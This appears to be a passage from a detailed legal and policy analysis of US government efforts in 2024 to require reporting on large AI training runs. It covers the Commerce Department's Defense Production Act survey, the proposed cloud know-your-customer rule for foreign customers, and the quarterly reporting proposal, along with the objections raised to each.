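| Enough models for defense companies to use | How many US companies were building such models, planned to, or had the hardware, and what the models were like | Whether to stimulate development or support particular types |
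| Models that work safely and reliably | How developers trained models to respond to different inputs, and how they tested them | How far defense companies could rely on a given model |
| Models that withstand cyberattack | Developers' security measures, resources and practices | Which models were secure enough for essential products |
| Preparation for hostile use | Dangerous abilities found in testing, such as help with biological weapons | Whether to invest in countermeasures or in safeguards against theft and misuse |

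The need for enough models fits the law best, because industry studies normally involve counting the companies that can make a product and asking what they plan to make. The reasoning on reliability and security is also sound, within limits. Before putting a model in a weapon, the military would want to know whether it behaves unpredictably or whether an intruder could manipulate it. But BIS's examples of current military use involved AI models in general. It said only that the very large models covered by the order "could" bring further gains, and it did not limit its questions to developers who wanted military customers.

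Preparation for hostile use is the hardest to fit into a study of industrial capability. A terrorist using a commercial chatbot to make a pathogen would be a security problem, but it has no obvious bearing on what American industry can produce. BIS connected the two by saying the government might have to invest in the defense industry's ability to respond. The connection is weak but not absurd, because the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security. A court that read the definition broadly would probably have accepted the connection.

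Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a law firm's commentary, suggests that BIS may have emphasized defense so heavily because of the legal source of its power. It adds that officials might use the survey answers to find models secure enough to buy. That use would make the survey look much more like ordinary work under the Act.

Another weakness is that BIS published this reasoning more than seven months after it sent the survey, and courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons it had at the time. BIS's own rules require an official to define an inquiry's scope and purpose before it starts, so an earlier statement may exist, but BIS has not published one. BIS did publish the reasoning in time for the quarterly rule, but a duty to report every quarter is harder to call a study than a one-time survey is. It looks more like supervision, even though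 section 705(a) does allow the government to require reports by regulation.

### Congress and the major questions doctrine

Several critics said the President had taken over a decision that belonged to Congress. Chilson pointed out that Congress was considering 28 bills on AI. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that none had become law and that the President had to fill the gap. He noted that this Congress had passed only 31 laws, half of them naming post offices. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, also defended using the Act as a response to congressional inaction.

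Connolly's complaint about Congress was fair but a poor legal argument. A President does not gain power because Congress is slow, as Representative William Timmons told the hearing. Nor does a President lose an existing statutory power because Congress is debating new bills on the same subject. Mehra cites *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, to show that courts need not accept a President's view of his own authority. Mehra is right about that, but Truman claimed power without a statute to support him, whereas Biden had section 705.

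Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress when the executive branch claims an extraordinary power of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court set it out in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022. Mehra says the cost of compliance and delayed products could be significant, though she has no dollar figures. She cites the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as evidence of political importance.

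The economic part of this argument is weak. BIS estimated that its quarterly reports would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. Even at an assumed rate of $200 an hour, that is $1 million, compared with Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million in computing for a single training run at the threshold. The order also gave Commerce no power to delay a model, so any delay would have come from the paperwork. The political part is stronger, since AI regulation plainly matters to a lot of people. But most state AI bills did not concern reporting training runs to a federal agency, and Congress clearly authorized the collection of industrial information. Mehra herself says only that it is "not inconceivable" that courts would extend the doctrine to executive orders of this kind.

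The doctrine would have been a bigger threat if Commerce had tried to use section 705 to approve or forbid models. The reporting section required neither permission nor government testing, though some critics suggested otherwise. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, for example, told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming" and that the order signaled a need to seek permission first. Precedent is a more reasonable worry. Chilson complained that the order offered no limiting principle, and a government could indeed make the same defense argument about robotics or biotechnology, though it could probably survey those industries under section 705 already.

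### Free speech and other objections

Because a language model's output is mostly words, critics raised a First Amendment argument that would not arise with steel. Mace asked whether developers should have to hand over test results about politics or religion. Thierer warned of "jawboning", in which officials privately pressure a company to change what it publishes. Chilson feared that people would avoid saying things to an AI system if they thought the government might disapprove.

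Mace's question had some basis in BIS's September proposal, which defined red-team testing to include the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and allowed questions about any "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of a model. A company that had tested for political bias might reasonably have wondered whether to report it. The four kinds of test that the 2023 order listed for the interim period mostly concerned security, although one, on influencing "real or virtual events", was vague.

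A general constitutional challenge would have been difficult. The government routinely requires businesses to file factual reports, such as tax returns, and the order did not tell developers what a model could say. Jawboning, or informal government pressure on companies, is a more serious concern. Confidentiality made it harder for officials to use a report to shame a company in public, but it would also have hidden any use of the report to apply pressure in private. There is no evidence that Commerce used the reports this way.

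Other objections at the hearing were practical:

- Mace said hackers had broken into Raimondo's own email account the year before, and doubted that Commerce could protect developers' secrets. She quoted John Villasenor, a Brookings fellow, who feared that the reports would give foreign adversaries a "target list".
- Timmons, who has a master's degree in cybersecurity, asked whether a chief executive or board member could go to jail for refusing to report. Thierer had no answer, and Turner Lee said enforcement needed more clarification.
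- Chilson thought some companies would keep their training runs below the threshold, or move abroad, to avoid the duty.

The statute partly resolves Timmons's point because it punishes a person who willfully refuses, so the outcome would depend on who in the company made the decision. Few developers seem likely to do what Chilson feared and accept a weaker model just to avoid some paperwork. Mace's point about hackers is the strongest of these, but it is a reason to store the reports carefully and doesn't bear on whether the Act permits them.

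### No lawsuit

Nobody appears to have challenged the survey in court. In January 2025, Mehra named no lawsuit and discussed judicial review only as a possibility. The 20 attorneys general had gone no further than sending a letter, and Thierer said at the March hearing that he had seen no reply to it.

The companies with the best standing to sue had little reason to. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and answering a survey took little effort. A company that sued would also have identified itself as a recipient and put its name to a case against safety reporting. The states had not received the survey, so they would have struggled to show that it harmed them. As a result, no judge ruled on whether section 705 covers reports like these. The survey would probably have survived a challenge, given the explicit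 power to conduct industry studies, but permanent quarterly reporting was less certain to.

### Attempts to write a new law

Some senators who shared the order's concerns wanted a firmer legal basis. On 16 April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wrote to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues who were working on AI legislation (U.S. Senate, 2024). Their letter proposed a "permanent framework" against four extreme risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons.

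The framework used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but would require much more than reporting. A developer would have to notify an oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks, and meet security standards. It would then need a license to release the model, which might be released openly if it was low-risk or only to vetted customers if it was riskier. Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware would also have to report it and verify their customers' identities.

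The senators left open who would run this. They suggested the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies modeled on the one that reviews foreign investment. The Department of Energy was a good candidate because it runs the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets.

On 19 December 2024 the same four senators, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, with a budget authorization of $50 million. It would have required developers to follow the office's standards for red-team testing and report on how they did so. Owners of data centers at roughly the order's threshold would have had to report the centers' location and ownership.

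The bill dropped the letter's explicit duty to give notice before training and placed its main control at release. A developer that wanted to release a model would evaluate it and submit the results, and the office could then open a review of up to 90 days. The office could prohibit release if it found that the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill did not expressly require the developer to wait for the decision, though it let the Secretary of Commerce set timelines by regulation.

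S. 5616 set much harsher penalties than section 705, where the maximum fine is $10,000. The bill provided for fines of up to $1 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model. The Defense Production Act plainly was not enough for licensing or banning models. The bill doesn't settle whether the Act was enough for reporting, since most of the bill dealt with powers that the president had not claimed in the 2023 order. The Senate referred S. 5616 to its Commerce Committee, and the bill lapsed fifteen days later when that Congress ended.

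## The January 2024 proposal that cloud companies report foreign customers

The January 2024 survey went to companies developing AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may excuse anyone with no physical presence in the United States. A foreign company that trained a model on rented American machines could therefore have avoided the survey. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, covered that case by proposing that US cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models. This "cloud rule" was still a proposal when Trump revoked the 2023 order.

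### An older plan against hackers

The cloud rule rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), not the Defense Production Act, so section 705's secrecy clause would not have covered the reports. IEEPA is a 1970s law that gives the President wide powers over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Presidents mostly use it for sanctions. Biden cited it for subsections (c) and (d) of section 4.2 in his message to Congress, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The emergency dated from 2015 and concerned cyberattacks from abroad.

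Much of the plan came from Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021), which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. According to the order, foreign hackers rented US servers, then moved elsewhere and destroyed the evidence before investigators could get the records. Trump's national security adviser, O'Brien (2021), called this a "loophole". *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) links the order to the SolarWinds hack, in which hackers tied to Russia got into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services.

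Trump's order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules. The department missed that deadline, then asked for public comments in September 2021 and received 21 responses. The effort then stalled amid industry opposition. Biden's order revived the effort, extended the identity checks to foreign resellers and added the reports on AI training. The proposed legal text lists Trump's order among its authorities but not Biden's.

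Allison and Triolo see the export controls on advanced chips as another motive for the proposal. From October 2022, Nvidia could not sell its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in the cloud. BIS would have learned from the reports who was doing this, but the reports would not have stopped it.

### Checking who the customer is

The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processors, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It also covered free trials. American companies that resold someone else's cloud services had the same duties as the original provider, but foreign subsidiaries of American companies did not count as US providers.

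Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program. Before opening an account, it would find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or has substantial control over it. If everyone was a US person, the rest of the rules did not apply. Otherwise the provider would collect

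- name and address
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or virtual currency wallet
- email address and telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer used the account, with dates and times

Trump's order had also asked for national identification numbers, but BIS dropped them as too burdensome. The provider could verify the other identifying details with documents or by other methods, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Its program would have to specify when it would refuse, restrict or close the account of a customer whose identity it could not verify. It would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, so that law enforcement could ask for them.

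BIS has no direct authority over foreign resellers, so it proposed to work through their American providers. A provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran their own customer identification programs. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

Every year the provider would certify to BIS that its program met the standards. It would also report its number of customers, all its foreign resellers, the number of foreign accounts it had not yet verified, and the tools it used to spot large AI training runs. A provider could be exempted from most of these requirements if it ran a good program to detect and stop abuse of its services, but it would still have to file the AI reports.

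The Secretary of Commerce could also impose "special measures" forbidding or restricting accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a particular country. These measures had to be based on malicious cyber activity using US cloud services, so training a large model would not have been enough. A measure could last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

BIS was inconsistent about how soon a measure would take effect. The preamble says 30 days after publication, but under the legal text no provider would have to act for 180 days. Trump's order also has a 180-day delay, but it applies only once, after the final rules, so the delay in the legal text may be a drafting mistake. Six months' public warning would give hackers ample time to react, and their speed was the reason for the rule.

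### What providers would report about AI training

A provider would have to report when it had "knowledge" that a foreign person's transaction "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. BIS took its definition of knowledge from the export rules. The definition includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. A provider that rented 100,000 chips to one customer therefore could not protect itself by choosing not to ask what they were for.

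BIS gave some less obvious examples. An American company might invest in a foreign start-up partly with cloud credits, with reason to believe the start-up would use them to train a covered model. A training job might begin below the technical limits and grow past them. Or an American company might train a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building. In that case, the company doing the training would report, not the building's owner.

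The report was due within 15 calendar days. According to the preamble, it would contain the customer's name, address, payment source, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, along with the existence of the training run. But proposed section 7.308, the actual legal text, asks for a good deal more:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- training practices, apparently including the type of AI chip (the wording is garbled)
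- policies for storing and protecting the model weights
- any security incident in the past four years that exposed weights or source code, or did other serious damage

This is close to what the 2023 order required from American developers, except that the first report did not have to include red-team results. BIS could ask follow-up questions about national security concerns, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer.

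BIS had not settled which models were covered. Its definition included any model that could help with cyberattacks or disinformation and that had either the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or other "technical parameters of concern". BIS planned to publish the exact conditions later in interpretive rules, and said they might include the amount of computing used in pre-training. It also called these determinations binding. Agencies can normally issue interpretive rules without public comment, but such rules are not normally binding, so a provider might have had grounds to challenge the ones BIS planned.

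Until BIS set the conditions, the 2023 order applied its general thresholds for models and clusters by default. An American developer had to report if either its model or its cluster met the threshold, but a foreign customer's training run was covered only if both did. A foreign developer could apparently have avoided being reported by using a somewhat smaller cluster for longer, or by splitting the run between two data centers. The default also had no lower threshold for biological models.

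### A training run rented through a reseller

Suppose a start-up in Brazil wants to train a model using slightly more than 10^26 operations. It rents a cluster in Virginia from a reseller in Singapore, which has an account with the American company that owns the machines.

| Time | Who tells whom | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the account opens | The start-up tells the reseller | Its identity, beneficial owners and payment details, which the reseller verifies and keeps |
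| Within 15 days of the transaction | The reseller tells the American provider | The start-up's details, the size and dates of the run, and its security practices |
| Within 30 days of the transaction | The American provider tells BIS | The reseller's report |
| Within 15 days of any further question from BIS | The American provider tells BIS | Whatever BIS asked for |

Without the rule, the American provider might know only that a reseller in Singapore had taken a very large block of chips. Under the rule, it would also learn who the reseller's customer was and how that customer paid. The reseller might well dislike this, since the provider could try to win the customer. The start-up would probably know about the disclosure, because identification programs had to cover notifying customers. The Brazilian government would find out only if someone chose to tell it.

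If the reseller did not report the run, the size of the order might still give the American provider enough evidence to count as knowing about it, and the provider would then have to report it. The provider would also have to ask the reseller for proof of compliance and cut off service if the reseller still did not comply.

A cluster exactly at the threshold would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a start-up that began training on the day it signed could finish before the report was due at BIS, though in practice customers probably book clusters of this size well ahead. BIS also defined a transaction to include a proposed one, so the reporting period might have begun before anyone signed.

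### Penalties and costs

The penalties came from IEEPA and were much heavier than those in section 705. The civil maximum was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run at the threshold would take $70 million of computing, which would put the maximum at $140 million. A cloud company that willfully violated the rule could face a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison, while an American developer that willfully refused to report its own model faced at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison under section 705.

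BIS estimated that the whole proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms and cost between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The low figure assumes that about 20 firms would each open only 100 covered accounts a year. That is hard to believe, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of a global cloud market worth roughly $180 billion, according to Allison and Triolo.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), whose members include cloud providers, estimated that customer checks would cost $2.5 billion a year. It applied the share of revenue that US banks spend on such checks, about 5.2 percent, to $48.6 billion of US cloud revenue. The estimate is probably too high, since banks must also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. But BIS's estimate of 20 minutes for an average AI report looks just as doubtful, since the form includes questions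 about four years of security incidents at another company.

### What a cloud company can see

SIIA objected that a provider normally sees only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of hardware. The provider does not know how the customer trains its models or protects the weights, and the customer may refuse to say. This is a good objection to the longer list in section 7.308, but not to reporting that a very large run exists, because the default test measured capacity.

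The wording was also too broad. SIIA pointed out that almost any purchase of computing "could result" in a large model eventually, and that BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data. That definition might include fine-tuning, the much smaller job of adapting a finished model. SIIA wanted BIS to delete "could result" and set narrow technical criteria. The criteria would have solved most of the problem, but deleting the phrase might have delayed reports until after the training.

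Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noticed a similar problem with "potential capabilities". Most recent language models write computer code, and any model that does could arguably help a hacker. They thought a compute threshold was imperfect but likely the best option. They also warned that a developer might spread a training run across several cloud companies so that none of them saw enough to report.

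Feldgoise and Dohmen complained, more basically, that BIS never explained why it wanted to monitor training at all. Hackers do not need to train a model when they can use an existing one, as criminals had recently done with Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Monitoring finished models for harmful uses might catch more hackers, if it were technically feasible. The complaint is fair for ordinary cybercrime but less persuasive for a foreign government or company building its own powerful model. However, BIS had justified the rule as a response to cyberattacks and did not clearly make the case for monitoring those developers.

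### Whether the checks would catch anyone

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the people the government most wanted to find would lie. They could use stolen payment details or shell companies, or buy accounts that someone else had already verified. ITIF cited Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years. In a joint letter with ten other trade associations, CCIA (2024) cited a presidential advisory committee's conclusion that identity checks were unlikely to reduce this kind of abuse.

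BIS had heard this argument in 2021. It replied mostly by making the program flexible and offering the exemption for providers that fought abuse in other ways. The trade associations, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) in its own comments, wanted to make those efforts the main approach.

The objection is convincing when applied to hackers who need a few servers for a few days. It is weaker for AI training, because $70 million of computing is too much to charge to a stolen credit card, and a customer that large usually deals with salespeople and engineers. A shell company could still hide the real owner. ITIF also warned that malicious developers could stay just below the compute threshold. ITIF wanted BIS to scrap both the identity checks and the AI reports, or at least to set criteria for judging later whether they worked.

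### Conflicts with privacy law

SIIA argued that the rule conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which bars cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process such as a subpoena, unless an exception applies. Those records include the names, addresses, telephone numbers and payment sources in an AI report. An executive order cannot override a statute, so BIS would have needed an exception or a good argument that IEEPA gave it enough power. Customer consent is one exception, and providers could perhaps have written it into their contracts, but SIIA expected foreign customers to resist.

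European law was another difficulty. In *Schrems II*, the European Union's highest court had struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, which the two sides had only recently replaced. SIIA and the joint letter warned that compulsory reports to the US government could endanger the new agreement. BIS said it had tried to respect foreign law and that the information was either unprotected or exempt, but it did not say which exemptions applied. The names of a company's individual owners are personal data, although the company's own name is not.

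Allison and Triolo raised a different legal risk, that a successful lawsuit over cloud reporting might weaken the sanctions that also depend on IEEPA. Some scholars already thought that presidents overused the law.

### Allies and departing customers

Feldgoise and Dohmen supported going ahead with the identity checks but advised BIS not to require the AI reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules. Otherwise, they argued, allied governments would resent their companies' plans going to Washington, and developers would move to foreign cloud companies, so the United States would lose both their business and the information in the reports.

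There were already signs of resentment. Allison and Triolo describe a report in which French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". ITIF feared that the rule would become "the CLOUD Act of AI reporting", a reference to the 2018 law that makes it easier for US courts to reach data on servers abroad. European governments have used that law as a reason to favor local cloud companies.

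Allison and Triolo also give the likely American reply, which is that the rule would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies, and that most of the important AI developers in friendly democracies had already agreed to share information about training voluntarily. In 2024, there were also few places outside the big American providers where a developer could find a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The risk of losing customers was therefore probably small at first, but it would have grown as other countries built data centers.

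The joint letter suggested limiting the AI reports to "countries of concern". This would have removed most of the friction with allies while keeping the reports on Chinese companies. But it would also have made the identity checks more important, because a Chinese company could rent computing power through a front company elsewhere. The associations that signed the letter also wanted weaker identity checks, and it is hard to see how BIS could have granted both requests.

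Allison and Triolo preferred an agreement under which developers would report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. American cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had reported. This would answer most complaints about sovereignty and trade secrets, but it would take years to negotiate, and Allison and Triolo admitted that bringing in China would be a significant challenge.

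## The September 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

The cloud rule dealt with foreign developers renting American machines. BIS also wanted to follow its January survey by requiring American developers to report every quarter. It published this proposal, the quarterly rule, in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and gave the public 30 days to comment. The rule would add a new section 702.7 to BIS's survey regulation. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, described it as a dry procedural measure that mostly required developers to send the government an email or two every few months.

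### Who would have to report

The duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", a term that included

- US citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they lived
- entities organized under US law, including their foreign branches
- any individual located in the United States, whatever their nationality

A branch is part of the same legal company, so an American developer could not have escaped the duty by training a model at its Dublin branch. A subsidiary incorporated in Ireland is a separate company, and the definition does not mention subsidiaries. BIS might have argued that the American parent was itself conducting the run, but the proposal does not settle this. A foreign company that trained a model in Texas without forming a US entity also fell outside the definition, although its employees there were covered as individuals.

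The proposal covered universities and research centers as well as businesses. Mozilla (2024), which began as an open-source project, asked what an American programmer would have to report to BIS after volunteering on an open-source model that later crossed the threshold. Such a person might not know who started the project or what was planned next. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) added that nobody may clearly own or possess a model built this way, although BIS planned to ask about both ownership and possession.

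This was mostly a problem for the future, because the largest open models of 2024 came from companies such as Meta, and few volunteer projects could afford $70 million of computing. BIS could have solved it by requiring whoever controls the training run to report.

### The two activities that triggered a report

The proposal required a covered person to notify BIS if it engaged in either of two "applicable activities" or planned to do so within six months. One was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster. BIS kept the 2023 order's main numbers but changed or clarified several details.

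| Subject | 2023 order | Quarterly rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Later stages of training | Not specified | Fine-tuning counts as training |
| Speed of a cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Networking in a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
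| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No such condition |
| A multiplication plus an addition | Not specified | Counts as two operations |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise twice the speed with it switched on. BIS removed two ways for owners of identical machines to report different figures by excluding sparsity and specifying how to count multiplications and additions. But it did not say which numerical precision to use, so their figures could still differ.

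The faster networking requirement would mainly have excluded older machines. Clusters of Nvidia's A100 chips typically used links of 200 gigabits per second, while H100 clusters used 400. The change would probably have made little difference, since it would take about 320,000 A100s to reach the computing threshold.

Dropping the single-site condition mattered more, because a fast enough link could now make two neighboring data centers one reportable cluster. But the legal text still refers to "data center networking", while the preamble has only "networking", so an owner could perhaps have argued that a cable between two sites did not count.

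*Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, suggested that a cluster threshold of 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate, because a cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in roughly a quarter. That estimate assumes the machines run at their theoretical maximum speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would take more than nine months. The lower threshold would also have covered any owner of about 10,000 H100s, a much larger group of companies.

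The definition of training was as broad as the cloud rule's and expressly included fine-tuning, but it did not settle whether later training of a model was part of the original run. A developer that pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later trained it further with 3 × 10^25 would exceed the threshold only if the two stages counted as one run. The trade group CCIA (2024) wanted BIS to list activities that did not count as training, and to adopt a common method of measuring computing based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers.

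The order's lower threshold covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, and that wording created a problem BIS would have had to address in the separate survey. Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, compared two models in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. The first model's training data is 60 percent biological, while the second uses twice as much data in total, 40 percent of it biological. The second model learns from a third more biological data, but the lower threshold would not cover it if "primarily" means more than half. Encode Justice suggested using either a stated percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data, and admitted that both were imperfect.

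### Filing dates and deadlines

On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company with applicable activities would email BIS a notification covering its plans for the next six months. Because the notifications would be three months apart, a run planned well in advance would first appear in one between three and six months before it started.

The notification itself could be short. The detailed information came afterwards, when BIS sent questions and instructions on how to answer them.

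| What the company had to do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Answer BIS's questions | 30 calendar days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notification or answer | 14 calendar days after BIS pointed out the problem, repeated until complete |
| Answer requests for clarification | 7 calendar days, unless BIS granted an extension |

The rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions or review the answers. It also added no penalties, since section 705 already provided them.

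A company whose applicable activities had ended would have had to email BIS an affirmation that it had none in each of the next seven quarters. After seven in a row, it could have stopped until it had something new to report. These emails would have taken little work, and they would have let BIS distinguish a company with nothing to report from one that had forgotten to file.

BIS's proposal does not define "plans", although the timing of every advance notice depends on that word. It does define "knowledge", a term its reporting duties never use. Mozilla asked when a project becomes "planned", since a start-up might have an idea for a huge model long before it has the money or chips to train it. A sensible test might have been whether the company had committed money or computing time to the run.

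### A run planned in February for June

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a company with no earlier filings decided on 10 February to start a training run of more than 10^26 operations on 10 June. This example uses invented dates for BIS's actions because the rule does not set them.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | The company makes its plan. It has no filing due until April. |
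| 15 April | It notifies BIS of the June run and of any other applicable activity planned before 15 October. |
| 25 April | BIS sends its questions. |
| 25 May | The company's answers are due. |
| 2 June | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete, which gives it until 16 June to correct it. |
| 10 June | Training starts. |
| 20 June | BIS asks for clarification, due on 27 June. |
| 15 July | The company files again, because the run is under way. |
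| 20 September | Training ends. |
| 15 October | The company files for the quarter in which the run ended. |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | It sends seven quarterly affirmations, and its duty ends with the last one. |

BIS would have learned of the run eight weeks before it started. The company could have started training on schedule while BIS was still asking for corrections, because the rule did not require it to wait for a reply or approval. Later filings would have taken less work, because the preamble required only additions, updates and changes to what the company had already reported.

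The end date depends on what the October filing must cover. According to the preamble, a report covers activities in the previous quarter and plans for the next six months. The legal text on notifications includes only the plans. On that narrower reading, the company would have nothing to notify in October 2025 and could send its first affirmation then, so its duty would end on 15 April 2027.

The more serious problem arises after training. Under the legal text, BIS sends questions after a company notifies it of applicable activities. If the company did most of its red-team testing in December and filed an affirmation in January, that filing would not trigger questions about the results. BIS could still have asked about them under its general section 705 power, and the preamble's language about updates suggests that it expected to hear about them. But the quarterly rule was supposed to let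 BIS collect red-team results routinely, and the drafting did not quite guarantee this.

### A run planned and finished between two filing dates

If the company already has a big enough cluster, BIS might get no advance notice of a training run. The company could file on 15 April with no plans to train a model above the threshold, decide on 20 April to train one, start on 1 May and finish on 20 June.

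The company would most likely have to report the run in its next filing, on 15 July, 25 days after the run ended. Read literally, the notification clause might not require this, because the run is no longer a plan. But BIS probably meant to include such runs, since another clause applies the duty to anyone who "engages in" an applicable activity, and the preamble expressly includes activities that occurred during the quarter. If BIS sent questions at once, the answers would be due in mid-August, when the model might already be on sale.

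The Berkeley research nonprofit MIRI (2024) noticed this gap and proposed that a company that unexpectedly decided on a reportable run should have to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. MIRI pointed out that this would also remove an incentive to start a risky run just after filing. Large runs usually take months to prepare, so an unplanned one would have been unusual in 2024, but it becomes easier as companies accumulate clusters that can finish such a run in weeks.

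Other groups wanted early warning of what a model could do:

- The Future of Life Institute would have required a report within a week of discovering unforeseen dangerous abilities.
- Palisade Research, a group concerned with threats from advanced AI, proposed five days for major improvements with imminent implications for national defense.
- Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to request information in the two weeks before or after a large training run, and in the two weeks before a model's public release. It cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a new model.
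- The think tank behind IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* wanted BIS to be able to request reports on sudden breakthroughs.

A duty to report an unplanned training run would have been easy to apply, because a company knows when it has decided to spend tens of millions of dollars. A duty to report unforeseen abilities is harder to enforce, since developers can disagree about whether an ability is dangerous or whether they should have expected it. But it may be more useful, because testers could discover a serious ability months after training ended, when the company had no new run to report.

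### Quarterly, twice a year or annually

Trade groups wanted less frequent reports. CCIA proposed filing once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also favored one or two reports a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) supported only annual reports.

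AI developers were more accommodating, and none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting in principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports every six months, more time to answer questions, changes to some definitions and secure handling of its information. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security.

Annual reporting would not have worked with a six-month look-ahead, because a company that filed every January would never have had to give advance notice of a run starting in September. BIS could have extended the look-ahead to twelve months, but developers often do not know what they will be training a year from now. Filing every six months would have closed that gap in principle, but BIS would have had no advance notice of any run planned after one filing and started before the next. MIRI accepted the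 quarterly schedule and thought that reporting less often than every six months would be insufficient. It also suggested tying the interval to the typical length of a large training run, so that reports would become more frequent if runs got shorter.

Combining Anthropic's schedule with MIRI's prompt notice of unplanned runs would probably have been better than the BIS proposal. Companies would have filed half as many routine reports, and BIS would have heard sooner about the runs it was most likely to miss.

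### The estimate of 5,000 hours

BIS estimated that the rule would affect zero to 15 companies and take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly report, which is roughly two weeks' work for one person. Those 83 hours are about 30 times the average that BIS allows for its industrial surveys. BIS described all the companies as "well-resourced" and certified that the rule would not have a significant effect on a substantial number of small businesses. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that the rule would affect few organizations, "if any, at present".

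CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all said that 333 hours a year was too low, but none offered its own estimate. The Chamber explained that a company would have to coordinate the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them, forecast customers' demand for computing and give legal advice. This sounds right, and 83 hours a quarter is little time for five teams.

In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, called the costs minimal compared with those of developing large models. Even if the paperwork took ten times as many hours as BIS estimated, at $200 an hour it would cost each company less than 1 percent of the cost of computing for a single run at the threshold. The objections to the deadlines were stronger than those to the cost, because senior engineers'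 time is scarcer than money and a seven-day deadline could fall at a bad time.

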